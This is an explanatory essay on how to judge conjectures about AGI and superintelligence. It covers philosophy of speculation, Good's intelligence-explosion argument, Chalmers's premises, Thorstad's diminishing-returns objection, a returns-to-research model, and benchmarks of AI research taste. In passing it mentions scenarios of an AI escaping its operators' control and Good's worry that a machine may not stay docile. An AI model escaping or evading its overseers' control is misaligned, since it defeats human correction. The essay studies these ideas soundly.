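# Speculation about artificial general intelligence and superintelligence: when it is reasoned conjecture and where prediction stops

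## What counts as reasoned conjecture about superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as a typical human. Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), is an AI system that far surpasses humans at virtually all tasks; stricter definitions also require it to surpass large groups of human experts. Since the 1960s, mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers and novelists have argued about what would happen if people built such machines, how soon that could happen, and whether anyone can say anything useful about it beforehand. No AI system is superintelligent yet, so a claim about what one would do or when it will arrive goes beyond the available evidence and is speculation, or conjecture.

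Speculation has a poor reputation. *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025), a hostile survey of speculative writing about AI, defines speculation neutrally as "conceptualizing beyond the factual", but finds the field vague and full of unfounded assertions. Some of it is, but physicists and biologists speculate too, and some of their speculations ended up in textbooks. Here, a speculation counts as reasoned if its author states the grounds and assumptions, so that other people can criticise them. This is a modest standard, and a speculation that meets it can easily be wrong.

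### Definitions and dates

Arguments about the far end of AI development often involve one more concept, the self-sustaining system: an AI system that could keep improving and keep its hardware, energy and supplies going without human labour. A superintelligence need not be self-sustaining. If it runs in an ordinary data centre, it depends on the people who operate the power station, replace the failed chips and mine the copper. Recursive improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, could raise a system's abilities a long way and leave that dependence exactly where it was. (When recursive improvement accelerates until machine ability is far above human ability, the usual name for it is an intelligence explosion.)

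The choice of definition matters most visibly in forecasts, which are claims that something will happen by a stated time or with a stated probability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, defines AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. This differs slightly from the definition above, since many cognitive tasks are unpaid and much paid work is physical. Larger differences appear in a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, which the RAND study reports. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

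The 69-year gap is puzzling because a machine that outperforms people at every task could presumably do every job. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap to deployment, reading full automation as requiring businesses to adopt the machines as well as engineers to build them. That may explain part of it, but the wording of the question also matters. They note that different framings of a single definition can move the estimates by 10 to 15 years. Reports that "experts expect AGI around 2047" and that "experts expect it next century" could therefore cite the same survey.

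People would still disagree even if they agreed on definitions. Sarma and colleagues also find that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timing and risk.

### Five kinds of claim

People often run together five claims about superintelligence that need quite different support.

| Kind of claim | Applied to superintelligence | What it needs |
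|---|---|---|
| Conceivable | The idea of such a machine makes sense | A description that does not contradict itself |
| Physically possible | No law of nature forbids one | Known physics, and ideally an existing object that does something similar |
| Technically possible | People could build one | A method, some working parts, and enough chips, energy and money |
| Likely by a date | One will probably exist by 2040 | Measured rates of progress, a reason to expect them to continue, and forecasters with a record |
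| Worth preparing for | Governments should plan for one now | The size of the stakes, the cost of preparing, and some plausibility |

Being able to imagine a scenario is little reason to think it could happen. Grba cites an account of science fiction in which every story centres on a fictional novelty that must be imaginable within the story's world but need not be possible in the real one. He concludes that fictional AI may supply metaphors for thought experiments but cannot serve as technology assessment. This seems right, and it applies equally to non-fiction that describes a scenario vividly without supporting it.

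The human brain proves that matter can be arranged to think at the human level, but not that matter can be arranged to think far above that level, or that a digital computer could do either. On this last point, Grba accuses the philosopher Nick Bostrom of treating the possibility of such a machine as too obvious to need explaining in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Grba points out that whether computation can reproduce human thought is disputed. His objection has some force if superintelligence is defined as a faster or larger human mind, but less if it is defined by performance, as it is here. A machine that does the tasks meets the performance definition whether or not it thinks as people do.

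Many things are physically possible that nobody knows how to make, so a claim of technical possibility needs engineering evidence. Some such evidence exists for AI. Sarma and colleagues see real predictive value in the growth of computing power, which follows from hardware economics, and in scaling laws, which are measured regularities in how models improve with more computing power and data. This evidence is most useful for predicting the next few steps along a curve and less useful far beyond the last measured point, where superintelligence lies.

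A conjecture is harder to assess when it includes a date. The natural way to judge a forecaster is by calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. About one in five of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster rates at 20 percent will occur. But the arrival of AGI is a single event, which is too few to measure calibration, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. They also find that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates, and they think this agreement between independent methods strengthens the evidence. The methods may not be fully independent, however, since survey respondents, market traders and modellers all read the same news.

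Sarma and colleagues argue that preparation need not wait for agreement on probabilities, and they compare it to defence planning. Planners work out a response to a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely one is. They choose scenarios that are plausible, consequential and demanding of preparation. A scenario is a detailed account of one way events could go, which need not be the most likely way. The argument is a good one, but it depends on a minimum standard of plausibility. Without one, any scenario with enough deaths would justify spending. A case for preparing therefore still requires evidence that the scenario is technically possible, even where it needs no date. It also depends on values, since two officials who accept the same forecast may reasonably disagree about what to spend.

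A common mistake is to use evidence for one kind of claim to support a different kind. Enthusiasts do this when they conclude that superintelligence is coming soon because the brain is a physical object, and sceptics do it when they conclude that superintelligence will never come because a predicted date has passed.

### Speculating without knowing that there is evidence

Philosophers of science have written little about speculation, considering how much of it scientists do. The fullest account is Peter Achinstein's *Scientific Speculation* (2019), which describes speculating as "introducing assumptions without knowing that there is evidence for those assumptions". Under this definition, people who don't know that there is evidence for an assumption are still speculating, even if the evidence exists and they strongly believe, with good reason, that it does.

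What counts as evidence then becomes crucial, and Schindler, in *Speculation*, a review of Achinstein's book of that name, sets out two answers. Let *h* be a hypothesis and *e* a fact. On the Bayesian view, *e* is evidence for *h* whenever

p(*h* | *e*) > p(*h*),

that is, whenever *e* raises the probability of *h* by any amount at all. Achinstein considers this too weak. He requires

p(E(*h*, *e*) | *e*) > ½,

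where E(*h*, *e*) means that one of the two correctly explains the other, or that some further hypothesis correctly explains both.

Suppose that *h* is "a superintelligence will exist by 2040" and *e* is "AI systems have improved quickly over the past five years". Rapid progress makes the arrival of superintelligence at least slightly more probable, so on the Bayesian view anyone who knows *e* is no longer speculating. Achinstein's standard is much stricter. It requires *h* to be more likely than not, because nothing can explain an arrival that never happens, and so the probability of the explanatory connection cannot exceed the probability of *h*. He also means objective probabilities, not personal degrees of confidence. Nobody knows the objective probability of superintelligence by 2040, so by his standard practically everyone who names a year is speculating, even if they turn out to be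 right.

Schindler objects that whether somebody is speculating should not depend on a philosopher's choice of threshold, and the example somewhat supports him. He also objects that Achinstein's definition is so broad that it counts Newton's law of gravitation as speculation, which he thinks is plainly wrong. His third objection is that the definition depends too much on the person. Someone who has never accepted the evidence for man-made climate change would count as speculating about the climate, when he is simply ignorant. This matters in practice for AI, because a laboratory's staff may have seen test results that outsiders have not, and the same claim would then be speculation when an outsider makes it but not when a staff member does. The definition at the start of this section avoids some of this problem by measuring a claim against publicly available evidence.

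Haufe (2019), in *Speculation*, a harsher review of the same book, objects to another part of Achinstein's category, the assumptions that nobody puts forward as true. One example is the imaginary incompressible fluid that the physicist James Clerk Maxwell used in 1855 to work out the mathematics of electric and magnetic fields. Haufe argues that saying such a thing lacks evidence makes no more sense than asking for evidence that Hamlet was of noble birth. Some writing about superintelligence is also meant only as a device for thinking something through, and its author should say so, because readers tend to take it for a prediction.

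Peden's *Speculation*, also a review of Achinstein's book, sums up three traditional positions on whether to speculate as slogans. Isaac Newton's conservative position is "Do not speculate!" Karl Popper's moderate position is "Speculate, but test!" Paul Feyerabend's permissive position is "Speculate even if you cannot test!", and he wanted scientists to multiply rival hypotheses even against the apparent evidence. Achinstein rejects all three. He argues that Newton did not follow his own rule. He also objects that Popper's rule doesn't specify when to test, and that atomic theory took centuries to produce empirical results. Feyerabend, he says, neglected the ways in which speculation can set science back. (Peden thinks this is unfair to Feyerabend, who would have said that comparing a theory with its rivals is a way of testing it.) Achinstein thinks that whether to speculate depends on the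 knowledge and aims of the person speculating. As Schindler says, he is disappointingly unclear about what standards follow from that.

Achinstein (2010), in *What to Do If You Want to Defend a Theory You Cannot Prove*, reconstructs how Maxwell defended the existence of molecules in 1875, when nobody could observe one. Maxwell began with reasons that did not depend on the theory's own success. Experiments had shown that heat is a form of energy and not a substance, and a stationary body still radiates heat, so he concluded that the heat must be the motion of parts too small to see. He then derived known facts from the theory, including Boyle's law relating the pressure and volume of a gas, and the known departures from it. Next he developed the theory well past anything he could check, including a formula for the spread of molecular speeds that had no direct test until the twentieth century.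 He also published a result that did not fit, which he called the greatest difficulty the molecular theory had yet met. The ratio between two measures of a gas's capacity for heat should have been 1.66 if molecules were points, and at most 1.33 if they could vibrate, but the observed value was 1.4.

Much of this carries over to superintelligence. An argument can begin from independently measured facts, such as the growth of computing power, and its author can say where those facts end and list the results that do not fit. One important difference is that molecules already affected the gases Maxwell's colleagues heated, whereas a superintelligent machine does not exist yet and has no effects to measure. The independent reasons therefore have to come from its predecessors, with an argument that they resemble it.

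### What a conjecture rules out

Popper's moderate position rests on a test for telling science from its imitations. Popper (1957), in *Science*, traces the test to 1919, when he noticed that the psychological theories of Sigmund Freud and Alfred Adler could explain anything. Either theory could account equally well for a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and a man who gives his life to save the child. Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, implied that stars close to the sun would appear slightly displaced. Astronomers could check this during an eclipse, and finding no displacement would have refuted the theory. Popper concluded that a good scientific theory forbids certain things from happening, and that the more it forbids, the better it is. He called it "a typical soothsayer's trick" to predict things so vaguely that the prediction can hardly fail.

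"Superintelligence is possible" does badly on this test. It has the same form as "unicorns exist", the example in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, which can't be refuted by failing to find a unicorn in one place because there might be one elsewhere. Likewise, failing to build a superintelligence this century would not show that nobody could build one in the next. Adding "some day" does not help. A single machine could refute the sceptic's claim that "no machine will ever do such-and-such", so by this test that claim is more scientific. The believer's claim would also be refutable if it included a date and said what a machine will be able to do by then.

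None of this makes an untestable claim worthless. Popper held that such claims can play a useful part, and that some become testable later, as the sun-centred astronomy of Copernicus did. (His separate argument that nobody can predict future knowledge bears on Vernor Vinge's claim about where prediction stops.)

Popper's ideas also apply to forecasters who postpone their predictions. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's laws implied, astronomers kept the laws, proposed an unseen planet and calculated where it had to be. Observers found Neptune in 1846. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this with Popper's view of the Marxists, who blamed counter-revolutionaries when capitalism failed to collapse on schedule, without saying which actions had caused the delay or what to expect next. A forecaster who moves AGI from 2030 to 2035 is doing what the astronomers did only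 if the explanation for the delay has consequences that someone can check before 2035.

Probabilistic forecasts are hard to test by Popper's standard, which requires a claim to rule something out. If someone gives AGI a 20 percent chance by 2030, neither outcome would refute the forecast. Only a large collection of such forecasts can be refuted, by turning out to be poorly calibrated, and for AGI that collection barely exists. In practice, forecasters can address this by also predicting nearer events, whose outcomes can be checked.

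### What a conjecture makes possible

In *Science & Speculation*, the philosopher Adrian Currie (2021) calls a hypothesis speculative when its purpose is to be productive: to open new research, to act as scaffolding for a theory or an experiment, to prove that something is possible, or to connect separate bodies of knowledge. Even a well-supported hypothesis can serve these purposes. Currie thinks Popper and Achinstein are wrong to define speculation by its logical form or its relation to the evidence. He also abandons his own earlier view that a hypothesis is speculative to the extent that interest in pursuing it exceeds the evidence for it.

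Currie still thinks evidence matters, but only for some uses of speculation. Suppose palaeontologists know that a lineage went extinct at about the time forests gave way to grassland. The guess that this change killed off the lineage connects what they know about the animal's diet with what they know about grasses, and it is only as good as the evidence for that connection. But a biologist who wants to prove that some organ could have evolved needs only one workable path, and does not have to show that evolution took it. Similarly, a detailed description of how an AI system might escape its operators' control can refute the claim that this could never happen without showing that it is likely. The description may also prompt an experiment on existing systems, which Currie would count as a success even if the result were negative.

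Currie tries to say when common complaints about speculation are fair. One complaint is that speculation merely repeats what people already believed. His example is a Smithsonian exhibit of *Tyrannosaurus rex* fighting *Triceratops*. According to a critic he quotes, there is no evidence for such a fight, and museums have shown it for generations because visitors enjoy duels. Grba similarly worries that science fiction has fixed certain ideas about AI in engineers' heads regardless of their merit. Currie says another complaint is fair when someone presents a hypothesis as established although it should be used only as temporary scaffolding. This would apply to a superintelligence scenario written to provoke research and then quoted as a forecast, though the fault may lie with the person who quotes it.

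The weakness of Currie's account is that a conjecture's productivity is no reason to believe it, since a false idea can keep many researchers busy. This does little harm when researchers are choosing what to investigate next, but a government deciding whether to build a power grid around a forecast needs to know whether the forecast is likely to be true. Currie's standard is therefore suitable for claims that something is possible, but Popper's is better for claims that give a date.

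The three philosophers agree that going beyond the evidence is not in itself a fault. They part over what has to make up for it. Popper wants exposure to refutation, and is unimpressed by anything that merely fits the facts. Achinstein thinks that demand too blunt for a theory whose tests may be a century off, and looks to the reasons a person has now. Currie would first ask what the conjecture is for. A conjecture about superintelligence can pass one of these tests and fail another, which is a good reason to ask about them separately. Five questions cover the ground:

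1. **What does it start from?** Measurements, an analogy, a definition and a story are all possible starting points, and they do not carry equal weight.
2. **Which step goes beyond the evidence?** In most arguments about superintelligence there is one, often a short one, where a claim that something is possible turns into a claim that it will happen.
3. **What would count against it?** The answer may be an observation, a missed date or an error in the reasoning. If nothing would, the conjecture might still be useful, but nobody should treat it as a forecast.
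4. **How does it state its uncertainty?** An author may give a probability, a range of dates, a list of unsolved problems like Maxwell's, or nothing.
5. **How has it fared?** Where the date has passed, this means comparing the claim with what happened. Where it has not, it means looking at whether the intermediate steps have occurred and whether the conjecture led to any research worth having.

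## I. J. Good's 1965 argument for an intelligence explosion

Most writers trace the idea of an intelligence explosion to Irving John Good, a British statistician who broke German codes alongside Alan Turing during the Second World War. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, already had the core of it. Once a machine is good enough to design a better one, he wrote, there will be an "explosion", machines will take over all the problems of science and technology, and the result may be a utopia or the extermination of the human race. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the version that people still quote. It fills one paragraph of a long paper and goes as follows:

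1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

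Good's ultraintelligent machine is a superintelligence in the sense used here, and his argument that it could design a better machine is hard to fault. If people designed the machine, and it is better than people at designing machines, it should be able to design something better than itself. One quibble is that no single person designs a computer, so a machine that surpassed every individual engineer might still design worse computers than a company with ten thousand engineers. Good does not discuss this objection, though it may not matter much, since the owner could presumably run many copies of the machine.

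Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow is a bigger problem. Even if every machine can design a better one, the improvements might shrink from one generation to the next, and the machines' intelligence could level off a little above that of the cleverest human. Or each generation might take longer than the one before, so that progress would continue without an explosion. Good gives no reason to rule out either possibility. His argument goes beyond the evidence at this step, and most of the later debate is about it.

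An article on the technology site Gizmodo points out that people who quote the paragraph almost always drop the proviso about docility, along with the paper's opening sentence, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." Good believed that humanity needed the machine and also that it might not obey. His remedy was for the machine to explain how to control it, but he gave no argument that it would. In 1959 he had written that the important thing would be to give such machines the aim of serving human beings.

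### Brains, money and a date

Most of the 1965 paper is about the brain. Good believed that nobody could design an ultraintelligent machine without a better understanding of brains or thought, so he developed a theory of how the brain stores memories and meanings. He started from the psychologist Donald Hebb's proposal that neurons form "cell assemblies" that fire together. Good added smaller subassemblies, some of which stay active after the whole assembly has stopped firing, and suggested that the meaning of a statement consists physically of the subassemblies it leaves active. He defended speculating on the grounds that the early stages of any project need it most.

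Good expected the machine to be a very large artificial neural network with many parts working in parallel. It would learn through positive and negative reinforcement, much as a child does, and would pick up the meanings of words without its designers first having to solve every problem of semantics. This prediction has held up well. The leading AI systems of 2026 are large neural networks running on highly parallel chips, and their developers train them partly by reinforcement. Good was less accurate on details, such as his suggestion that the artificial neurons might communicate through tiny radio transmitters. His argument for an intelligence explosion does not depend on these predictions, since it applies to a machine of any design that meets his definition.

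Good also tried to estimate the machine's value. Somebody had put the economist John Maynard Keynes's value to the world at £100,000 million or more. Good suggested that the machine would be worth a million times as much, a "megakeynes", but warned that its value might be negative. Simulating a brain and body at ten dollars per artificial neuron might cost a hundred billion dollars. He doubted that anyone would provide more than a "millikeynes", or £100 million, and thought even that might be hard to raise without building the machine first.

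Good's remark about cost matters more for the argument. A critic had said there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a person, since people already make human brains by having children. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine at all, it was "fairly probable" that they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. He gave no source for the factor of two.

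Good thought it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would exist before the end of the twentieth century, but none did. He also thought that large computers would surely be running at a billion pulses per second by about 1980, a speed that commercial processors did not reach until around 2000.

Good's wrong date does not refute his argument, because the date is not one of its premises. He claimed that an explosion would follow the first ultraintelligent machine, and a machine built in 2040 would test that claim as well as one built in 1990. He also called his date only "more probable than not", which allowed for it being wrong. But the date is some evidence about his judgement. He looked at neuron counts, pulse rates and costs, and wrongly concluded that the first machine was close. His guess that the next step would cost only twice as much therefore deserves less trust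 too. Anyone who believes in the explosion today needs better support for it than Good's confidence.

### Chalmers's reconstruction

The philosopher David Chalmers supplied the most careful version of the argument. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set it out as numbered premises because this shows opponents exactly what they have to deny. (His own quotation from Good stops just before the proviso about docility.) He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, which is close to AGI as defined here, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse, so it is a demanding kind of superintelligence. The argument is:

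- **Equivalence:** There will be AI before long, absent defeaters.
- **Extension:** If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, absent defeaters.
- **Amplification:** If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, absent defeaters.
- **Conclusion:** There will be AI++ before too long, absent defeaters.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision to ban the research. Chalmers does not count everything that could prevent superintelligence as a defeater, because that would make the conclusion nearly trivial. Even so, supporters of the conclusion could attribute a century without superintelligence to a defeater.

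Chalmers gives two reasons to accept the equivalence premise. The brain appears to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. And evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. Neither reason helps much in predicting when this will happen. In 2010, Chalmers thought he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he put the chance of it by 2100 at more than one half. He also conceded that AI's long history of overly optimistic predictions should make people revise their beliefs significantly.

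The extension premise depends on how people build the first AI. Biological reproduction makes human-level intelligence, but getting better at it does not produce geniuses, so Chalmers says it is not an "extendible" method. A perfect simulation of a brain has the same drawback. Machine learning looks more promising, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer. The AI systems of 2026 were built with machine learning, and developers have extended the method repeatedly. This is good evidence for the premise, although it comes from systems below the level of intelligence at which the premise has to hold.

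The amplification premise contains Good's original reasoning. Suppose that some system creates a more intelligent one, which creates a still more intelligent one, and so on, with each step at least as large as the first. The series eventually reaches AI++. To guarantee steps of that size, Chalmers needs to assume that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems, which he calls a proportionality thesis. He considers this the crucial assumption and the best one for an opponent to attack. If a 10 percent gain in intelligence led to a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on, the machines would keep improving forever but never exceed their starting level by more than about 21 percent.

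Chalmers also shows that the argument doesn't need a single quantity called intelligence. It needs one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and another that people care about and that rises along with it. This answers critics who think "general intelligence" is a confused idea, but it also means that each ability needs its own evidence. Programs that write better programs might also do better science, which Chalmers finds more plausible than the idea that they would become happier.

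### The objection from diminishing returns

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, disputes the argument at the point Chalmers identified. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence makes sense and that machines may come close to the human level, but he denies that anyone has given good reason to expect the rapid, sustained growth the argument then requires. He says the hypothesis is an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, which its defenders have not produced, though he does not call an explosion physically impossible.

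His main reason for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending yielded more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it yielded less than one. Computer chips are a closer comparison. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but only because the industry kept adding researchers and money. Over that period, semiconductor research productivity fell by a factor of eighteen.

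Thorstad also warns about extrapolating growth curves. World population grew so fast in the mid-twentieth century that a famous model published in 1960 gave an infinite population for 2026. The actual population in 2026 is a little over eight billion. An intelligence explosion requires fast growth to continue while intelligence rises by several orders of magnitude, and fast growth at the start is weak evidence that it will.

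He also objects to what counts as growth. According to *Summary*, an online digest of his paper, exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear improvements in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. This objection seems less convincing, because "linear" depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies the expected odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Chalmers had already noted that any measure of intelligence on which his argument works can almost certainly be rescaled into one on which it fails. An explosion depends on how much faster a better machine does research, whatever its score.

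Chalmers had already tried to answer the worry about diminishing returns with what Thorstad calls the observational argument. He argued that a small difference in ability can matter a great deal, because Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person, yet the difference in what they could design was enormous and included the computer. This is a fair point about differences within the human range, but it doesn't show whether design work would yield as much improvement for the fiftieth generation of machines as for the first. It also credits Turing alone with the computer, which took many people to develop.

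The more effective reply is that falling research productivity is compatible with an explosion, as Thorstad's own example shows. Between 1971 and 2014, the transistor count doubled about 21 times, while research effort rose eighteen-fold, or a little over four doublings. Each doubling of effort thus accompanied about five doublings of the transistor count. Ideas were getting harder to find, but the chips improved much faster than the difficulty grew. Progress didn't accelerate because people did the research, but it would have if the chips had done the research themselves and had become better at it in proportion to their transistor counts.

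Economists have had a similar argument about the whole economy. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu found that explosive growth was "hard to avoid" once AI could replace human labour, even after they allowed for declining research productivity. In their model, it occurs when α, the returns to inputs that can be accumulated, such as machines and AI workers, is as low as 0.68. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* argues that α can be this low only if new knowledge fully makes up for the diminishing returns to those inputs, which it considers a very large assumption.

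Thorstad can accept all this and still say that the burden of proof lies with the other side, since he presents diminishing returns as one of five reasons for doubt, not as a proof. But accepting it does shift the debate to how quickly returns diminish, because both sides agree that they do. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had already recast Good's argument as a quantitative question about the returns on reinvested cognitive work in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*.

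### How fast returns would have to diminish

A simple model shows which number matters. Let *S* be the level of AI software, measured by how much useful work it gets out of a fixed stock of chips, and let *R* be all the research that has ever gone into it. Suppose that

*S* = *R*^*r*,

so that each doubling of cumulative research doubles the software *r* times. Now let AI do all the research on that fixed hardware. Better software means more research per month, so *R* grows at a rate proportional to *S*:

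d*R*/d*t* = *kS*,

where *k* is a constant.

To double *S*, cumulative research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). The next doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the last one did, but the software doing it is twice as productive. Dividing one by the other, each doubling takes

2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^((1−*r*)/*r*)

times as long as the one before. If *r* is greater than 1, the doublings get shorter. If it is less than 1, they get longer.

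Suppose the first doubling takes six months. With *r* = 1.2, each doubling takes 0.891 times as long as the one before, so the second takes a little over five months. The times form a geometric series that adds up to 0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.891), or about 4.6 years, and the equation puts infinitely many doublings within that period. No real software can become infinitely good, so the equation must break down before then, partly because of physical limits. With *r* = 0.8, each doubling takes 1.19 times as long as the one before, and the tenth takes nearly two and a half years.

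| *r* | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Time to become about 1,000 times better (ten doublings) | Formal blow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.83 | about 9,000 years | never |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 12.3 years | never |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 5 years | never |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 3.1 years | 4.6 years |
| 3.6 | 0.61 | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |

The outcomes at 0.8 and 1.2 differ less than the words "explosion" and "slowdown" imply. A thousandfold improvement in twelve years would still be extraordinary. Small changes in the assumptions produce very different futures when the value is further from 1.

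Published estimates of *r* cover most of this range. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that fully automated AI research could cause an explosion in software alone. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) modeled how such an explosion would depend on *r*, on how much automation speeds up research at first, and on how far software is from its ultimate limits. They let *r* range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2, and estimated a probability of about 60 percent that an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one. That estimate depends on the uncertain value of *r*, and a reader whose best guess was 0.7 would get a much lower figure from the same model.

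The range is hard to narrow. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) show that on a path of steady growth, the return to research, *r*, equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Neither rate is well known. The estimates of efficiency growth they collect range from 1.5-fold a year, for small models in the first stage of training, to tenfold a year, for the whole process of building a model. If research effort triples each year, which roughly matches their figures for staff and chips, *r* is about 0.4 for a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency, 0.8 for a 2.5-fold gain, 1.1 for a 3.5-fold gain and 2.1 for a tenfold gain. Nobody outside the companies knows how much computing power recent models took to train or how much the companies spend on each kind of research, and Cunningham and colleagues ask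 them to publish both.

They also explicitly reject Good's "unquestionably", because an explosion may not follow if returns diminish fast enough or if some necessary input runs short. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, and use the weaker term "self-sustaining acceleration" for progress that speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. In their fuller model, *r* is one of three factors whose product must exceed 1. The other two are how much research effort rises when AI gets more capable, and how much more capable AI gets when algorithms improve. The simple model above sets the product of these two to 1.

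That assumption could fail in either direction. If people still had to do a tenth of the research at their old pace, and nothing else could proceed without it, research could never go more than ten times as fast, however good the AI became. Experiments also need chips, so even a brilliant researcher may have to wait for them. Some parts of the work also leave little room for improvement. If a piece of code already runs at half of a chip's theoretical speed, perfecting it can only double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think growth spurts are likely, in which AI quickly finishes the parts of the work it is good at and then has to wait for the rest. Factories and robots could relieve some of these shortages, but much more slowly.

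They raise another possibility that Chalmers would recognise. AI's ability to improve AI algorithms, where success is easy to check, could amplify itself and explode without AI getting much better at the broad range of economically valuable work that people care about.

From the data available in September 2026, they estimate that the loop would sustain itself if a one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Engineers' reports of how much faster AI makes them suggest that the actual effect has been about 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared. By this estimate, the acceleration was not yet self-sustaining, although the effect was growing. The calculation is rough because it relies on those reports.

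### How much of the research AI can do

By Good's definition, an ultraintelligent machine would be able to design machines. Actual AI systems have acquired parts of that ability well before becoming ultraintelligent. They write code and run experiments, and by 2026 the leading laboratories were reporting that AI did a large share of their research work. It was less clear whether AI could decide which experiments to run, a skill that researchers call taste. As late as December 2025, *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* reported being "quite confident" of the claim in its title, based on a test in which models had to judge research papers.

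In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested models' taste by letting them make the decisions and observing the results. They wrote eight new AI research tasks, including choosing training data, fine-tuning a model and making a model resist hostile prompts, and kept the details secret so that no model could train on them. The model being tested described each experiment in words, and a separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code, ran the experiment and reported back. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100, a powerful Nvidia chip, within 120 hours of real time.

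The comparison group was 24 human experts, many from places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, who were paid to read up on the subject first. At least two experts attempted each task with the same coding agent and the same limits, and only the best human attempt counted. The main measure is the compute multiplier. If the best expert needed 20 hours on the chip to reach some score and a model needed 10, the model's multiplier is 2.

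Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the 20 models, with a multiplier of 2.3. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because there were only eight tasks and results varied greatly between them. An average attempt cost $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for a human, including salary. Among the best models at each date, the multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3 months since (interval 1.7 to 5.0). Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident about the trend than about any single model's figure.

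A second measure shows a much slower trend. It ignores how long a model took and compares only the quality of its final result with the expert's. By this measure, the doubling time was 14.6 months over the whole period, with no sign of acceleration. The two measures can diverge because scores tend to improve slowly late in an attempt, so a model that is slightly better than the expert may pass the expert's final score hours earlier and still finish only slightly ahead. Both numbers are correct, but headlines will report the three-month doubling, which describes reductions in computing time.

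The models also had weaknesses that the multiplier does not show. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was due to chance. Jaffe and Sherburn also tested versions of four tasks with the scoring method hidden, as it often is in real research. The multipliers of two models fell by about half on these versions, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance.

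They also looked for original ideas. Of 540 final submissions by models, most either tuned a known recipe or combined known components, some modified a component, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. The human submissions contained no new components either, so forty hours on one chip may be too little time and computing power to invent one. The result leaves open whether AI can keep up its progress once the known ideas run out, which is a version of Thorstad's worry.

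*rTaste* (2026), a benchmark that appeared at about the same time, points out that TasteVal gives the agent its problem. In *rTaste*, agents start from an existing paper and choose what to test. Good's argument needs machines that can choose problems as well as solve them, since a designer that only solves problems set by others still depends on them.

TasteVal therefore supports Good's premise about designing machines and the simple model's assumption that AI does the research, but only for one important part of the job. It also supports a possibility that Chalmers raised but was unsure about, that recursive improvement could begin with systems below the human level overall. It does not measure *r*, and a machine can be an excellent researcher in a field where each new discovery takes far more work than the last.

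Jaffe and Sherburn put their growth rate into other people's forecasting models as a naive extrapolation, not as their own forecast. In the AI Futures Model, this moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028, assuming that the untested parts of taste, such as choosing problems, improve as fast as the tested parts. Cunningham and colleagues' model treats better taste as extra computing power for experiments. With this addition, progress sustains itself across most of the range they consider plausible for the returns to better researchers, but only if the laboratory employs no human researchers. If a third of the research budget still goes to people, progress sustains itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30 percent of the budget.

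## Vernor Vinge's 1993 claim that prediction stops at superhuman intelligence

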